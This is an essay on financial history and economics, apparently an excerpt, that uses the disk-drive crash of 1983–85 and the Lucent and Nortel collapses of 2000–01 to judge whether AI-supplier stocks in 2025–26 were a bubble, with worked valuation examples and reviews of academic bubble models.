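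implied share = company's market value ÷ value of the whole industry

Competitors' implied shares cannot total more than 100%, but those of the twelve alone came to 108%. If the twelve could have expected to capture 60% of the industry's value, they would have been worth $3 billion, 44% less than their price.

An investor who looks at one company at a time will miss that an industry as a whole is overvalued. Suppose ten companies enter a new market and investors price each as if it will win a fifth of it. Any one of them could reasonably hope to, but at most five can, so the ten together are priced at twice what the market is worth. Stevenson and Sahlman argue that each investment in disk drives seemed sensible in isolation, but that together they were "a prescription for disaster". They also argue that investors had the data to anticipate the collapse in prices.

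Uncertainty about which company will win doesn't justify the prices. If each of the ten companies has a one-in-ten chance of taking the whole market, each is worth a tenth of it and the total is again 100%, because a fund that owned all ten would own the whole market whichever company won.

The test's weak point is its estimate of the industry's value. If the disk-drive industry had been worth $8 billion, the twelve companies would have accounted for 68% of it, which is high but possible. Investors also can't use the test to tell which companies are overpriced or when their shares will fall.

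When Gartner warned about AI data centres in October 2026, it made a similar calculation for the owners of equipment instead of its makers. Each data centre may look profitable in its owner's forecasts, but Gartner thought that together they needed more than twice the revenue they would get.

### Falling shares and growing sales

Demand for drives seems to have held up while the shares fell. Novel Investor reports that industry sales "didn't disappoint" against the forecasts, though it gives no figure. In February 1984 demand was still outpacing supply, according to BusinessWeek's *The Disk-Drive Boom Has Suppliers Spinning* (1984).

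The best figures, from Uttal's *The Hard Times in Hard-Disk Drives* (1985), cover compact drives for desktop computers. Sales grew 320% a year from 1981 to 1984. Uttal expected them to grow only 26% in 1985, to about $1.2 billion. The twelve companies had lost most of their value by then. But the three-year average could hide weak sales at the end of 1984, and shareholders may have seen the slowdown coming.

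The 26% rise in revenue understates the growth in the number of drives sold, because prices were falling fast. Seagate, one of the two largest makers, cut its prices by 35%. If every maker had done the same, the industry would have had to sell 94% more drives to raise revenue by 26%. Drive makers' shareholders lost heavily even though unit sales may have nearly doubled.

Drive makers were hit harder because 10 to 15 large customers bought more than 80% of the industry's drives. IBM accounted for half of Seagate's sales in the first half of 1984, then almost stopped buying from it in the middle of the year. IBM was also making more of its own drives, much as Amazon and Alphabet now design some of their own AI chips.

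The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Tandon, the other large maker, sold IBM about $232 million of products in its 1984 financial year and only $91 million the next. Tandon made many of its own components and kept those factories running as orders fell, then cut prices almost 50% to clear the unsold stock. In the last quarter of its 1985 financial year it lost $85.1 million on sales of $54.7 million. Seagate avoided losses mainly by backing out of contracts with its component suppliers, which shifted some of the damage to them.

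Uttal gives these results for the latest four quarters, with shareholders' returns for the 12 months to October 25, 1985:

| Company | Sales | Net profit | Shareholders' return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tandon | $309.9 million (−23%) | Loss of $51.0 million | −56% |
| Seagate | $254.3 million (−26%) | $3.1 million (−89%) | +3% |
| Quantum | $128.0 million (+35%) | $22.2 million (+47%) | +8% |

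Seagate's shareholders made a small gain in a year when its profit almost disappeared, presumably because the share price had already fallen in expectation of this. Quantum sold more advanced drives to many customers and was growing quickly, but its shares traded at only nine times profit. Two years earlier, the twelve listed drive makers had traded at an average of 54 times profit. A drop from 54 to nine would cut a share price by 83% even if profit stayed the same.

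### Survivors and later slumps

*Capital Market Excesses And Competitive Strength* (Bygrave, Lange and colleagues, 2000) re-examined the disk-drive industry 15 years later. Only a handful of the start-ups had survived, but together with IBM they dominated the world market. The boom had hurt most investors but had done no lasting harm to the American industry. Lerner is more critical of such booms in *Boom and Bust in the Venture Capital Industry*, arguing that venture funds do much less for innovation when they pour money into one fashionable sector.

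Even the drive makers that survived did not necessarily make their investors rich. The number of drive makers peaked at more than 90 in 1985 and fell below 20 by the end of the century, and the industry's growth brought "only modest profitability", according to the Computer History Museum's *1996*.

Picking the survivors was also hard. Uttal thought companies like Quantum would probably survive if they were well managed and lucky, and Seagate would shrink. According to Christensen, Quantum largely missed the move to 5.25-inch drives, its revenue was "evaporating" by 1986–87, and it had to rebuild its business around a subsidiary's smaller drive. Seagate, though, was still in business in 2015.

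Drive makers kept building too much capacity. They raised about $700 million from investors in 1987 and spent most of it on expansion. James Stone, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, described the result as "profitless prosperity" in the Los Angeles Times' *Driven by Trends*. Drive makers added capacity again after a fair year in 1992. In 1993 prices fell an average of 28–55%, depending on the size of the drive, and most of the six main independent makers lost money even though their combined sales rose about 6%, StorageNewsletter reports.

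Disk-drive makers' shares remained prone to sudden falls. In January 2004 Seagate reported slightly higher revenue and profit than a year earlier but said it would miss its profit forecast for 2004. Its shares fell 21.6%, and those of its rivals Maxtor and Western Digital fell 15.1% and 14.3%, according to Tech Monitor. eWeek noted that all three companies were profitable at the time. Later, Seagate's quarterly sales rose 6% and met forecasts, but its profit fell 70% and its guidance was weak. Its shares lost 16% in a day, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *Seagate Warning Drags Down Western Digital*.

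### Lucent's two warnings in 2000

The telecom collapse is easier to follow day by day. Four of the largest falls were at Lucent Technologies, a leading American maker of telecom equipment, and its Canadian rival Nortel Networks:

| Date of fall | Company | News | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 6, 2000 | Lucent | Quarterly profit about a third below forecasts | 28% |
| July 20, 2000 | Lucent | Profit a cent above forecasts, but weak guidance | 19% |
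| October 25, 2000 | Nortel | Profit a cent above forecasts, revenue 2.5% below | 29% |
| February 16, 2001 | Nortel | Guidance for 2001 sales growth cut from 30% to 15% | 33% |

In January 2000 Lucent forecast earnings of 36–39 cents a share for the quarter, while analysts expected 54. Other suppliers' shares fell with Lucent's that evening but jumped the next day, Nortel's by 18% and Ciena's by 26%, because Lucent had told analysts that the problem was specific to Lucent (CNNfn's *Lucent lags in heavy trade* (2000)). Robert Wilkes, an analyst at Brown Brothers Harriman, blamed component shortages and Lucent's failure to foresee demand for higher-capacity fibre.

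A miss should help a company's rivals if it shows that customers are going elsewhere, and hurt them if it shows that customers are buying less. Investors took Lucent's miss as a sign that customers were going elsewhere, and they were right, at least for a while. Nortel's revenue in the third quarter of 2000 was 42% higher than a year earlier.

When Lucent issued its July warning, it also reported that quarterly sales had risen 20% and that profit was 30 cents a share, a cent more than analysts had forecast. But sales of its older telephone switches were weakening, and sales of newer products were not growing fast enough to make up for the decline. CNNfn's *Lucent drops on warning* (2000) reported that the company's guidance implied profits of about 36 and 29 cents a share for the next two quarters, while analysts had expected 42 and 41.

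The shortfall over the two quarters came to 18 cents a share, while the share price fell by $12.13, or 19%. Martin Pyykkonen, an analyst at CIBC World Markets, cut his profit forecast for the following financial year by only 7%, so most of the fall in the share price must have come from doubts about later years or investors requiring a higher return.

### Nortel's revenue miss in October 2000

On October 24, 2000, Nortel reported that its third-quarter revenue had grown 42% to $7.31 billion, less than the roughly $7.5 billion analysts had expected. It also forecast that revenue and profit per share would grow 30–35% in 2001, according to CNNfn's *Nortel sparks sell-off* (2000). The next day the shares fell 29% to $45.

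The worrying figure was Nortel's revenue from optical equipment, which sends data through glass fibre as light. It was still 90% higher than a year earlier, but it had fallen slightly from the previous quarter after growing by more than 20% a quarter, fast enough to double in a year.

The fall spread to other suppliers. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, and Applied Micro Circuits, which designed chips for optical networks, each lost 25%. Ciena lost 20%, the fibre maker Corning lost 18%, and the SOX fell 7.2%. The shares had been expensive. Before the fall, Applied Micro Circuits, for example, traded at about 189 times the profit that Drew Peck, an analyst at SG Cowen, expected for its 2001 financial year. Peck told clients that shares on such multiples "don't fare well in the face of any negative trend", CNNfn reported.

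Nortel said that telephone companies had built up too much equipment and were using it up before buying more. Excess stock of this kind differs from the duplicate orders that misled Cisco, because customers have taken delivery and the supplier has already counted the sales as revenue.

Suppose telephone companies keep enough equipment in stock for the next quarter's installations, and installations grow 20% a quarter. In the third quarter, growth unexpectedly stops.

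| Quarter | Installed | Stock at the end | Bought | Bought if growth had continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 96 | 173 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 207 |

Purchases fall by a third in the third quarter, although the telephone companies install as much equipment as before. They had been buying equipment to install and to add to their inventory, and now they use up part of that inventory. In the fourth quarter purchases recover to 120, but investors had expected 207.

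Tom Astle of Merrill Lynch called Nortel's weak quarter "an unusual temporary event" and a chance to buy the shares. As the example shows, purchases do recover once customers have run down their excess inventory, but only to the level of installations, and the lost growth may not come back. An investor who bought at $45 had lost 56% by mid-February.

### Nortel's internal forecasts and early revenue

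According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2007) in a civil fraud case against Nortel, the company's managers already knew that the outlook was much worse than the 2.5% revenue shortfall suggested. This makes the 29% fall look less excessive. A week before the results, the managers' forecasts put 2000 revenue more than $1 billion below expectations and first-half 2001 revenue $1.5 billion below. They told the public that guidance for 2000 had not changed.

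Shareholders who sold in October could not have known this, but their pessimism was more accurate than Nortel's guidance. When a company's managers know more than its investors, it can be sensible for investors to react strongly to a small shortfall.

The SEC alleges that Nortel then hid the slowdown by counting revenue early. Starting in November 2000, Nortel asked customers to buy equipment that would stay in its warehouses. Accounting rules let a company count such a sale before delivery only if, among other conditions, the customer asks for the arrangement. Nortel allegedly proposed the arrangement itself, drafted letters for customers to print on their own letterhead, and offered discounts, deferred interest and more time to pay. This moved more than $1 billion of revenue into 2000, and other improper entries brought the total to about $1.4 billion.

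| Fourth quarter of 2000 | As reported | Without the early revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $8.82 billion | $7.42 billion |
| Growth from the third quarter | 21% | 2% |
| Growth from a year earlier | 34% | 13% |

Although a complaint contains only accusations, Nortel itself reversed about $1 billion of the warehouse sales when it corrected its accounts in 2005. Recording the revenue early also made the later fall worse, because equipment counted as sold in December could not add to revenue in the spring, and investors who believed the December figures expected more growth from a higher starting point.

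### Suppliers' loans to telecom customers

Telecom suppliers also lent customers money to buy their equipment. These loans, known as vendor financing, let suppliers sell to young telephone companies that could not pay in cash.

Suppose a supplier spends $60 million making a network and sells it for $100 million. The customer pays $20 million and borrows the other $80 million from the supplier. The supplier reports a $40 million profit straight away, although it has so far received less cash than it spent. If the customer fails and the supplier recovers a quarter of the loan, the supplier has received $40 million in all and has lost $20 million on the sale.

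When a company that borrowed from its supplier fails, the supplier loses a customer as well as the money it lent, whereas a bank would lose only the money. The failed company's used equipment may also come on the market at a low price and compete with new equipment. Investors who learn that customers are short of cash therefore have reason to lower their estimates of both a supplier's past and future profits.

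By early 2001 many young telecom companies were short of cash. NorthPoint, which sold fast internet connections, filed for bankruptcy in January. Shares of its competitor Covad had fallen from a 52-week high of $66.63 to $2.88, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nortel, Corning Plunge on Outlook*.

Suppliers had to borrow too. In February 2001 Lucent was struggling to get $4.5 billion of new credit from its banks. Its chief executive, Henry Schacht, told the bankers, "We don't want to do this, but we are out of time." Within a few months, rating agencies had cut Lucent's debt from a solid "A" almost to junk, the grade for risky borrowers.

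Nvidia's agreements with OpenAI and CoreWeave rely more on share purchases and promises to buy computing capacity than on loans. If a customer fails, a shareholder usually recovers less than a lender. But a customer that raises money by selling shares does not have to repay it, so it is less likely to fail than one that borrows. Nvidia is also far more profitable than Lucent was in 2001. Nvidia's risk is more like Lucent's where its customers are neoclouds that have borrowed heavily to buy Nvidia chips.

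### Nortel's guidance cut in February 2001

On February 15, 2001, Nortel cut its growth forecasts for the year from at least 30% for both sales and operating profit to 15% for sales and 10% for operating profit. Its shares fell 33% to $20 the next day, the Associated Press (2001) reported.

Newspapers wrote that Nortel had cut its profit forecast by two thirds. That is true of the growth rate, which went from 30% to 10%. The profit itself was about 15% lower than before, because a company that grows 10% instead of 30% earns 110 instead of 130. The other part of the fall came from the price investors would pay for each dollar of expected profit, which dropped by about 21%. (The two falls compound to 33%.)

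Safe interest rates are unlikely to explain that part, because the Federal Reserve had already cut rates twice that year. Investors must have expected less growth after 2001 or wanted a higher reward for risk. Operating leverage helps explain why Nortel expected profit to grow more slowly than sales. Ken McGee, an analyst at Gartner, said suppliers were learning that revenues "go away a heck of a lot faster than the expenses do".

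Corning, which counted Nortel among its largest customers, cut its own sales forecast that day and lost 21%. JDS Uniphase also lost 21%.

The two one-day falls account for only part of Nortel's decline. The shares lost 68% from their close of $63.31 on October 24 to $20 on February 16, including a 34% drop between the two falls, from $45 to $29.75. The share price was a better guide to what followed than the company's guidance, which still forecast 15% growth when the shares reached $20. Sales then "plummeted" through the rest of 2001, according to the SEC, and Nortel went on to cut two thirds of its workforce.

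### Comparing the earlier cases with AI suppliers

| | Disk drives, 1983–84 | Telecom equipment, 2000–01 | AI suppliers, 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitors | More than 70 at the peak | A few large equipment makers and their parts suppliers | Few chip makers, many neoclouds |
| Buyers' finances | Mostly large computer makers, some with weak sales | Large telephone companies and young ones running out of cash | Profitable hyperscalers with shrinking free cash flow, and indebted neoclouds |
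| Spare capacity | Shortage in early 1984, price war by 1985 | Customers held equipment they had not installed | Shortage of chips and memory, but late data centres |
| Valuation | 54 times profit | More than 100 times expected profit for some parts suppliers | About 60 times profit for Broadcom in June 2026 |
| What an early miss revealed | A supplier could lose its main customer while the market grew | Lucent's own mistakes, then customers' excess stock at Nortel | At Broadcom, no increase in the forecast for 2027 |

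Broadcom's price-to-earnings multiple is a rough estimate. The fall in its market value in June implies that it had been worth about $2.2 trillion, and it was earning about $37 billion a year at that quarter's rate. The multiple is close to the drive makers' in 1983, but one company cannot represent the whole industry. Broadcom's quarterly profit had also nearly doubled in a year, and accounting charges for past takeovers reduce its net income relative to the cash it generates.

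Among AI companies, the neoclouds look most like the drive makers. Many of them rent out much the same Nvidia processors, they raised money easily during the boom, and they depend on a few large customers who can also build their own data centres. The adding-up test should be most useful for them. Chip makers are better protected from new competitors, who would need years of design work and access to TSMC's factories, whereas a new drive maker in 1985 could assemble its product mainly from bought-in parts.

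The chip makers' position is more like Nortel's. In October 2000 Nortel blamed its weak revenue partly on slow installation of equipment that customers had already bought. Delays in finishing data centres could hold up the installation of AI equipment in the same way. If cloud companies take delivery of servers before a data centre is ready, chip sales run ahead of the computing in use, and the gap doesn't appear in a supplier's revenue until orders fall.

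Hyperscalers, the main buyers of AI infrastructure, have large profits from advertising, software and shopping, while telecom buyers such as NorthPoint and Covad depended on investors to pay their bills in 2000. A sudden stop in orders is therefore less likely now. The buyers' profits give suppliers' share prices less protection, since Nortel lost more than two thirds of its value before it had forecast any fall in annual sales.

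### Misses that did not lead to a collapse

People study the disk-drive and telecom cases because they ended badly, so they are a poor guide to how often a miss leads to a long slump. Suppose hardware suppliers' shares have fallen sharply 100 times after a miss, and a long slump followed 20 of those falls. If histories cover 18 of those 20 cases but only four of the other 80, a reader will find that a slump followed 18 of 22 misses, or 82%, when the true figure is 20%.

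A fair test would include every large fall and follow the shares for several years. Payne and Thomas's study of quarterly results was broad enough to avoid this problem, but it did not cover whether the shares later recovered.

There are some counterexamples, even within the telecom boom. Lucent's shares closed at $54 the day after its January 2000 warning, and by July 19 they had risen 19%, to $64.50. Another warning the next day erased that gain. Nortel's and Ciena's shares fell with Lucent's in January but recovered within a day.

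Nvidia's fall in January 2025, during the DeepSeek scare, is a stronger counterexample. The reported losses imply that the company was worth about $3.5 trillion before the scare and about $3.9 trillion just before its worst week in November 2026, so investors who sold during the scare missed a full recovery. However, the news concerned a possible fall in future orders, and Nvidia had not reported weak results.

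These recoveries are also a small, selected sample, but they suggest looking at whether customers are still buying after a fall. Lucent's rivals recovered because customers were still buying, and Nvidia recovered as spending on AI chips kept rising. At the time of Nortel's October miss, however, its customers already had more equipment than they could use.

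## Whether sharp falls show that prices were a bubble

A bubble is a period when prices are higher than reasonable forecasts of future profits can support, given what people could have known at the time. A boom can therefore end badly without having been a bubble, for example when investors pay a fair price for a risky venture and it fails. A bubble can also deflate slowly, without a crash.

Many people use the word "bubble" more loosely. Pástor and Veronesi (2004), in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, note that it can simply mean a long rise in prices followed by a sharp fall. The Nasdaq Composite was a bubble in that sense. It rose from 1,114 in August 1996 to a close of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000, and was back at 1,114 in October 2002. But calling it a bubble in this sense doesn't tell us whether people who bought in March 2000 made a mistake they could have avoided.

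### The argument from the crash

People who infer a bubble from a crash usually rely on something like this argument:

1. Prices fell a long way in a short time.
2. The companies' prospects cannot have worsened that much so quickly.
3. The price after the fall was about right.
4. The price before the fall was therefore too high.
5. Reasonable investors would have known that it was too high.

The first premise is easy to check and is true of AI infrastructure stocks in 2026, but the second is often false. In the earlier valuation example, losing one year of fast growth cut the company's value by 23%, and investors can learn of lost growth like this in an afternoon.

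The third premise, usually unstated, is that the price after the fall is accurate. Forced selling can push a price below what the shares are worth, in which case part of the fall is underpricing rather than the correction of an earlier overpricing.

The last step is the weakest, because a price that looks too high in hindsight can have been fair at the time. A ticket with an even chance of paying $100 or nothing is worth about $50 before the draw, so paying $50 for it is rational even if it loses and becomes worthless.

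### A market whose size nobody knows

Barbarino and Jovanovic (2004), in *Shakeouts and Market Crashes*, built a model in which every investor is rational, yet share prices climb for years and then collapse. Companies build capacity to serve a new market, and each unit earns a steady income as long as total capacity does not exceed the size of the market. Nobody knows what that size is, only that capacity has not exceeded it yet. When capacity does exceed it, the price of the product drops to zero and growth stops.

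Two equations give the value of a unit of capacity before that happens:

v = p + C(n)

v = p + βv′ × [1 − F(k′)] / [1 − F(k)]

- v is the value today of one unit of capacity, and stands for the share price.
- p is the income a unit earns each year.
- n is the capacity that the whole industry adds this year.
- C(n) is the cost of adding one unit, which rises when the industry adds more.
- β is the discount factor, the amount investors would pay now for 1 next year.
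- v′ is the value of a unit next year if the market still has room for it.
- k is capacity this year, and k′ is capacity next year, so k′ = k + n.
- F(k) is the probability, judged at the start, that the market is no larger than k.

The fraction in the second equation is the chance that demand exceeds next year's capacity, given that it exceeds this year's. A unit is therefore worth this year's income plus the discounted value of next year's unit times the chance that demand still exceeds capacity. The first equation holds because companies keep building until a new unit costs as much as they expect it to be worth. An existing unit is then worth its income this year plus the cost of building another.

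Barbarino and Jovanovic assumed that market sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which most markets are small and a few are enormous. When capacity grows from k to k′, the chance that the market has room for the expansion is then (k/k′)^ρ, and they estimated ρ = 0.57 for telecom. If capacity grows by 30%, from 100 to 130, that chance is (100/130)^0.57, or 86%, which leaves about a 14% chance of overshooting.

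Suppose each unit earns 10 a year, the discount factor is 0.9 and the cost of a new unit rises in proportion to the amount the industry builds. If the industry starts with 100 units and adds 30, it then develops like this for as long as the market has room:

| Year | Capacity | New capacity | Chance of overshooting | Value of a unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 14% | 56.0 |
| 2 | 130 | 32 | 12% | 59.4 |
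| 3 | 162 | 34 | 10% | 62.2 |
| 4 | 196 | 36 | 9% | 64.7 |

In the first year, the second equation gives 10 + 0.9 × 59.4 × 0.861 = 56.0. The first equation gives the same answer, because a new unit costs 46.0.

The price rises 16% in three years although each unit still earns 10. Investors have good reason to grow more optimistic, because each successful expansion makes a large market more likely. An observer who forecast the price from past income would still call the rise irrational.

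Investors also earn high returns for as long as the boom lasts. Someone who buys a unit for 56 in the first year receives 10 at once, which leaves 46 at risk. If the market has room, the 46 becomes 59.4, a gain of 29%. After accounting for the 14% chance of losing everything, the expected gain is only 11%, which is the return that a discount factor of 0.9 requires.

Nearly a third of such markets would crash by the fourth year. Investors would have priced the risk of a crash correctly every year, but a historian looking back at a market that crashed later would see several years of large gains followed by a total loss, and might conclude that investors had ignored the risk.

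### Rising building costs and a declining hazard

The price rises before the crash only under two conditions. One, which follows from the first equation, is that building costs rise with the amount built. If a new unit always cost the same, v = p + C would never change. Companies would respond to greater optimism by building more, and competition would keep the price of existing capacity constant.

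The other condition is that the hazard declines as capacity grows. The hazard is the chance that the next small addition to capacity will overshoot, given that none has so far. Under the telecom estimate, adding 30 units carries a 14% risk of overshooting when capacity is 100 and a 1.7% risk when it is 1,000. If the hazard stayed constant, a successful expansion would give investors no reason to feel safer about the next one. The industry would then add the same amount every year, and the price would stay flat.

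A declining hazard fits a world in which "most new markets are duds", as Barbarino and Jovanovic wrote in the version published in 2007. A market that has already grown large is probably not a dud, so further growth looks more likely. City and company sizes follow this kind of pattern, but Barbarino and Jovanovic had no direct evidence that market sizes do.

AI equipment fits the first condition in part. Strong demand raised memory prices in 2026, but technical progress keeps making computing cheaper.

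### Why equipment suppliers crash too

Barbarino and Jovanovic extended the model to the companies that make the equipment. High demand raises both the number of units these companies sell and the price of each, because each extra unit costs more to make.

Suppose a supplier's first unit costs 1 to make, its second 2, its third 3 and its fourth 4, and the market price equals the cost of the last unit made. If customers want three units, the supplier sells them at 3 each and makes a profit of 3. If they want four, it sells them at 4 each and makes a profit of 6, so a one-third increase in orders doubles its profit.

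When customers discover that they have too much capacity, they stop ordering and the supplier's profit disappears, so its shares collapse at the same time as its customers' shares. This is an extreme case of the accelerator principle, because capacity in the model never wears out and so never needs replacing. A supplier that also serves other industries loses only part of its value. Nvidia is closer to the extreme case than Intel because it earns most of its money from data centres.

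### Why telecom may have built too slowly

Barbarino and Jovanovic conclude that, given what people knew during the telecom boom, capacity should have grown faster and the crash should have come sooner. Most accounts instead blame companies for building too much too quickly.

In the model, building reveals how large the market is. The company that expands bears the risk, but every other company learns from the result, much as all the owners in an oil field learn from one owner's test well. Since a company ignores this benefit to others, it builds less than would be best for everyone. Building in a hurry makes equipment more expensive, but in the model part of the higher price goes to suppliers as profit, so not all of it is a loss to society.

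The conclusion about the pace of building depends on crashes being fairly harmless. In the model, the only loss from a crash is the value of the capacity. When companies have borrowed heavily, a crash can also bankrupt them, hurt their lenders and put people out of work, and a faster expansion might make these harms worse.

### Weak points of the model

The model shows that prices can crash even when investors are rational, so a crash alone does not prove that investors were irrational. But because the model assumes rationality, it cannot be evidence that telecom investors were rational, and it does not show that any particular boom was sensible.

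The model also unrealistically assumes that the market has a fixed size and that customers who pay full price for the last unit they need will pay nothing for one more. Actual demand for computing changes as AI models improve, and lower prices bring in new uses. Growth in demand could fill a glut of AI data centres within a few years, so a rational fall in share prices should be smaller than the total loss in the model, and the shares could later recover.

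Companies in the model learn the exact size of the market in a single moment, but in reality this took much longer. In their 2003 draft, Barbarino and Jovanovic acknowledge that telecom prices fell much more gradually than the model predicts. Nortel's shares fell in several steps over months, as investors learned a little more each time.

The estimate of ρ is also fragile. Barbarino and Jovanovic had no data on market sizes, so they inferred ρ from telecom share prices. They took an average ratio of profit to price of 0.056, growth in the telecom share index of 6% a year and a discount factor of 0.9, and reported that the market had a 96% chance of surviving each year. But their formula gives (1 − 0.056) / (1.06 × 0.9), or about 99%. That would make ρ roughly 0.15 and reduce the risk from a 30% expansion from 14% to 4%. Their 2003 draft used ρ = 1, which implies a 23% risk for the same expansion.

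The model fits telecom history worst in the late 1990s, the years that people usually mean when they talk about a bubble. It underpredicts the growth of share prices, sales and investment in those years. Irrational optimism could explain the part of the rise that the model misses.

### How often steep rises end in crashes

Fama, an economist known for arguing that markets price shares efficiently, defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". This definition can be tested because, if bubbles exist, shares that have risen steeply should do badly afterwards.

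Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, looked for every US industry between 1926 and 2014 whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a return of at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from a slump. They found 40 such run-ups and followed each for two years, counting a fall of 40% or more from any point in that time as a crash.

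Twenty-one of the 40 crashed. The steeper the rise, the more often a crash followed:

| Minimum rise in two years | Run-ups | Share that crashed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

Across all industries and months, the chance of a crash within two years was 14%. The pattern was similar abroad, where 53 of 107 run-ups were followed by a crash.

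Yet investors who bought after a 100% rise did no worse than the market on average. The 40 industries returned 7% over the next year and nothing over two years, and any difference from other shares was small enough to be due to chance. Some kept rising, such as health-care shares, which doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three years. Even the run-ups that ended in a crash rose another 30% on average before peaking, about six months after they first met the study's test.

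Fama is therefore right about average returns, at least for rises of around 100%, but wrong if he means that nothing about the future is predictable. Greenwood and colleagues also found signs that helped distinguish the run-ups that crashed. In those run-ups, volatility had risen more, companies had issued more shares, newer companies had gained more than older ones, and prices had accelerated more. Sales growth did not help identify crashes in the US data.

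Forty run-ups are a small sample, and they are not independent, since four were part of the technology boom of the late 1990s. Greenwood and colleagues also say that the link between steep rises and crashes does not show whether markets are efficient, because investors may have been responding sensibly to good news until bad news arrived.

The results don't settle whether prices were a bubble. Average returns were close to the market's, as Barbarino and Jovanovic's model would predict, because the survivors' gains make up for the crashes. But in their model a market becomes safer as its share prices climb, while in the data a crash is more likely after a steeper climb. This mismatch doesn't rule out the model, because industries with soaring shares may also be expanding faster, which is risky even in the model.

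A crash is still some evidence of a bubble. If half of all 100% run-ups were bubbles and 80% of those crashed, about 26% of the others must also have crashed to give the overall crash rate of 53%. Seeing a crash would then raise the probability of a bubble from 50% to about 75%. The true proportions are unknown, but under any plausible ones a crash makes a bubble more likely without proving there was one.

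The SOX more than doubled in the six months to June 2026 and showed at least two of the warning signs. Its rise was abrupt, and large AI companies such as Alphabet were planning to sell new shares. On November 20 it closed 42.5% below its peak, past the study's 40% threshold for a crash. But the study used monthly returns, and at the end of November the index was only 35.5% below its peak.

### What uncertainty adds to a share price

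Uncertainty about growth can justify a higher share price. Suppose a company pays 1 next year and investors require a return of 10%. If the payment is certain to grow 4% a year for ever, the company is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04), or 16.7. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the company is worth either 12.5 or 25, an average of 18.75. Expected growth is 4% in both cases, but the company with uncertain growth is worth 12.5% more. This is because faster growth adds more value than slower growth removes.

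When investors learn that growth will be only 2%, the price falls by a third, to 12.5. The uncertainty that raised the price also made a sharp fall possible.

Pástor and Veronesi used this idea to defend the Nasdaq's prices of March 2000. In their introductory example, investors require a return of 20% and the share price is 50 times next year's dividend. Justifying that price takes growth of 18% if investors know the growth rate, but expected growth of 13.06% if they are uncertain about it, with a standard deviation of four percentage points.

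That example depends heavily on its highest growth rates. The possible rates run up to 19.99%, just below the 20% at which the formula gives an infinite price, and the fastest tenth of them supplies about two thirds of the value. Pástor and Veronesi's full model avoids this problem by assuming that competitors eventually end a company's unusual profits. In that model, the uncertainty needed to explain Nasdaq prices also produces price swings close to the real ones. They conclude that irrationality isn't needed as an explanation, though they don't claim that investors were fully rational.

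*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) gives another reason why shares can fall even when a technology succeeds. While few companies use a new technology, its failure would hurt only them, and investors can protect themselves by owning other shares. Once the whole economy depends on it, investors can no longer do this, so they demand a higher return, which lowers share prices. Good news about the technology raises expected profits but also makes it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on it. Eventually the second effect outweighs the first, and prices fall. Investors cannot predict the fall because they don't know in advance which technologies will spread. Historians see a bubble each time because they study the technologies that did. Share prices and volatility during the spread of American railways before the Civil War, and of the internet,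 fit the theory.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found a serious problem with this theory: it predicts that prices will rise and then fall only if the economy must decide on one fixed date whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting now, so risk jumps. If companies can adopt whenever they like, risk builds gradually and prices keep rising under realistic assumptions.

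They also looked for the theory's distinctive pattern, a period when prices fall while profitability keeps rising. Internet shares did not show it, since their profitability fell along with their prices. AI shares had not shown it up to December 2025 either, since their prices and profitability had risen together.

The second half of 2026 looks more like the signature of a bubble. The SOX fell by more than a third while Broadcom, TSMC and others were still reporting strong growth. But the signature also requires expected profits to keep rising. Investors who had expected even faster growth, or had been too optimistic, could also have sold while reported profits were at a record.

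### The debate about AI shares in 2025 and 2026

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The CAPE ratio divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. *The AI boom* (Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ratio was close to its historical peak for the S&P 500 in August 2026. CEIBS's *AI Bubble* notes that in October the index traded at 19.0 times the profits forecast for the next year, slightly below its five-year average of 19.8.

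Fast profit growth can produce both results. If average past profit is 10 and next year's forecast is 20, a price of 380 is 38 times past profit and 19 times forecast profit. The lower ratio is reassuring only if the forecast is right, and forecasts made during a spending boom may include profits that will disappear when the spending slows. Both ratios also cover the whole market, so they are weak evidence of whether chip shares in particular were too expensive.

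Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the fund manager GMO, says in *Valuing AI* (2026) that the US market is in a bubble. He counts any price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend as a bubble. This rule is easy to apply, but it is not based on likely profits, so it cannot distinguish a bubble from a lasting change in the economy. Grantham acknowledges a few such changes among more than 300 cases, including oil after 1970.

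Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, predicts that adding more data and chips will not produce the general intelligence developers hope for, and that the planned $5 trillion of data-centre investment will therefore fail to make a profit. The technical argument is now much less convincing, because models improved a great deal in 2026. The financial argument can still hold, since even a capable model may earn too little to pay for its computing.

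In March 2026 John Higgins, chief markets economist at Capital Economics, argued that the AI stock bubble had already burst but that a bubble in earnings was still growing (Rogelberg, 2026, *One AI bubble has already burst*). On this view, a normal price-to-earnings ratio does little to protect investors, because the earnings may be temporary. The Next Web reports that profits of Nasdaq-100 companies were growing 19% a year at the time. Chip shares reached a record in June, so anyone who had sold because they thought the stock bubble was over did so too early.

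The best arguments that prices were not a bubble are based on profits and spending. According to Fortune (2026), the big AI companies have less debt relative to earnings than WorldCom did, and Nvidia and Meta already report strong profit growth from AI.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) examines what the largest technology companies must believe to spend so much. Capital spending at five of them rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. This spending makes sense if they expect a boom that would multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. Depending on how many booms occur, AI would add 5 to 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030.

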